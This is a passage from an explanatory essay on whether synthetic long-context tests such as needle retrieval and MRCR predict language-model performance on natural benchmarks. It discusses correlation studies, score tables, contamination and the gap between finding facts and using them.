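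The strongest evidence for synthetic tests comes from Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*. They attached a small question to each of many random strings, scattered these through unrelated documents, and asked models to find particular strings and answer the attached questions. Across 11 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, scores on the easiest version correlated at 0.95 with the average of three natural benchmarks. Versions with misleading near-matches or several steps of calculation correlated at 0.94. An existing synthetic test, Oolong-synth, correlated at only 0.17, so whether a test is synthetic does not determine how well it predicts scores on natural benchmarks.

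Scores on the easiest version ranged from 5% to 74%, which helps explain why that version did so much better than HELMET's simple needle. With only 11 models, though, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.95 runs from about 0.8 to 0.99. The models also varied widely in size, and only some were trained to reason. A stronger model does better on almost any test, so some of the correlation may have little to do with long documents.

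Xiao and colleagues then trained a model on about 4,000 of these synthetic items, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 54.0%. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the same model improved on other tasks after training on the synthetic ones. But two of the six benchmarks are largely synthetic, and the training may also have improved the model's reasoning in general.

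Developers of the leading models now often report scores on MRCR, a test from OpenAI. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a test in which the model reads a long synthetic conversation where a user makes the same request several times, then has to reproduce the response to a particular one. These scores are for the version with eight of these repeated requests, called needles, at or near a million tokens. They come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), on the personal site yage.ai, and from the blog of CodingFleet, a software vendor.

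| Model | Prompt length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million tokens | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million tokens | 24.5% |

All three companies have since released stronger models, but the table shows that this kind of test could separate the leading models of early and mid-2026, which the simple needle test no longer could. The differences are harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as the model it replaced. It may have become worse at handling long documents in general, or only at this kind of retrieval. Telling which would require testing it on natural tasks of similar length.

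At shorter lengths, there is a little evidence that MRCR predicts performance on the three natural benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues list scores for six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The models' rankings by MRCR and by average score on those benchmarks have a correlation of 0.89. With so few models, one or two changes in rank would alter that figure considerably.

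### What a predictive check requires

A useful check needs many models, because rank correlations are imprecise when few are compared. Even with HELMET's 35 models, a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.85. The real uncertainty is larger, because several of the models belong to the same families and so are not independent.

Scores also have to vary across models on both the needle test and the natural benchmark. A natural benchmark is useless for this purpose if every model scores near zero, and so is a needle test if every model scores perfectly. To show that a test measures the ability to handle length rather than general ability, a researcher should compare how much each model's score drops between short and long versions of the same task.

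Contamination of the natural tasks is harder to deal with. A model trained on many summaries of a famous novel can summarize the book without using the copy in the prompt, so its score on the natural task will overstate its reading ability. A synthetic test that measured reading perfectly would then seem to predict natural scores badly. Contamination can also raise the correlation between two natural benchmarks if both reward memorized facts. This could explain part of the 0.92 correlation between HELMET's questions with retrieved passages and its questions about long documents.

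Researchers can check whether a model is answering from memory by asking the same questions without the document or by changing the document. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) alters facts in real public documents so that a model answering from memory gets the question wrong. It uses the altered documents for training, but they would suit a predictive check equally well, since most of the text stays natural. *LongBench Pro* (2026) uses only unaltered natural documents and treats RULER and MRCR as controlled diagnostics. Its documents are closer to what people use, but some may be in a model's training data.

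### A valid test that forecasts badly

The needle test is a good measure of retrieval. A model that returns a random seven-digit number from the middle of 128,000 tokens has retrieved it from the prompt, regardless of how well the model summarizes documents. Using the test to forecast performance on a natural task also requires that differences in retrieval skill cause most of the differences between models on that task.

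Suppose a task requires a model to find a fact and then use it. Model A finds 99% of facts and uses 40% of them correctly, so it succeeds 39.6% of the time. Model B finds 95% and uses 80% of them correctly, so it succeeds 76% of the time. The needle test correctly ranks A above B at finding facts, but B is the better model for the task.

Experiments suggest that using the facts is often harder than finding them. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models and found that they did worse as the input grew, even when they could retrieve the evidence perfectly. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a study of 18 models, found that performance varied with input length even on simple tasks. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits from doubts about long prompts.

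Failing a needle test is usually more informative than passing it. At 128,000 tokens, Ministral-8B scored 12.8% on HELMET's synthetic recall set, zero at ranking passages and 0.4 at answering with citations. A model that can't find an exact string at that length is unlikely to manage tasks that depend on finding a particular passage. But Ministral-8B still scored 84.4% on in-context learning, only two points below GPT-4o, because it could learn to classify from thousands of examples without locating any one of them.
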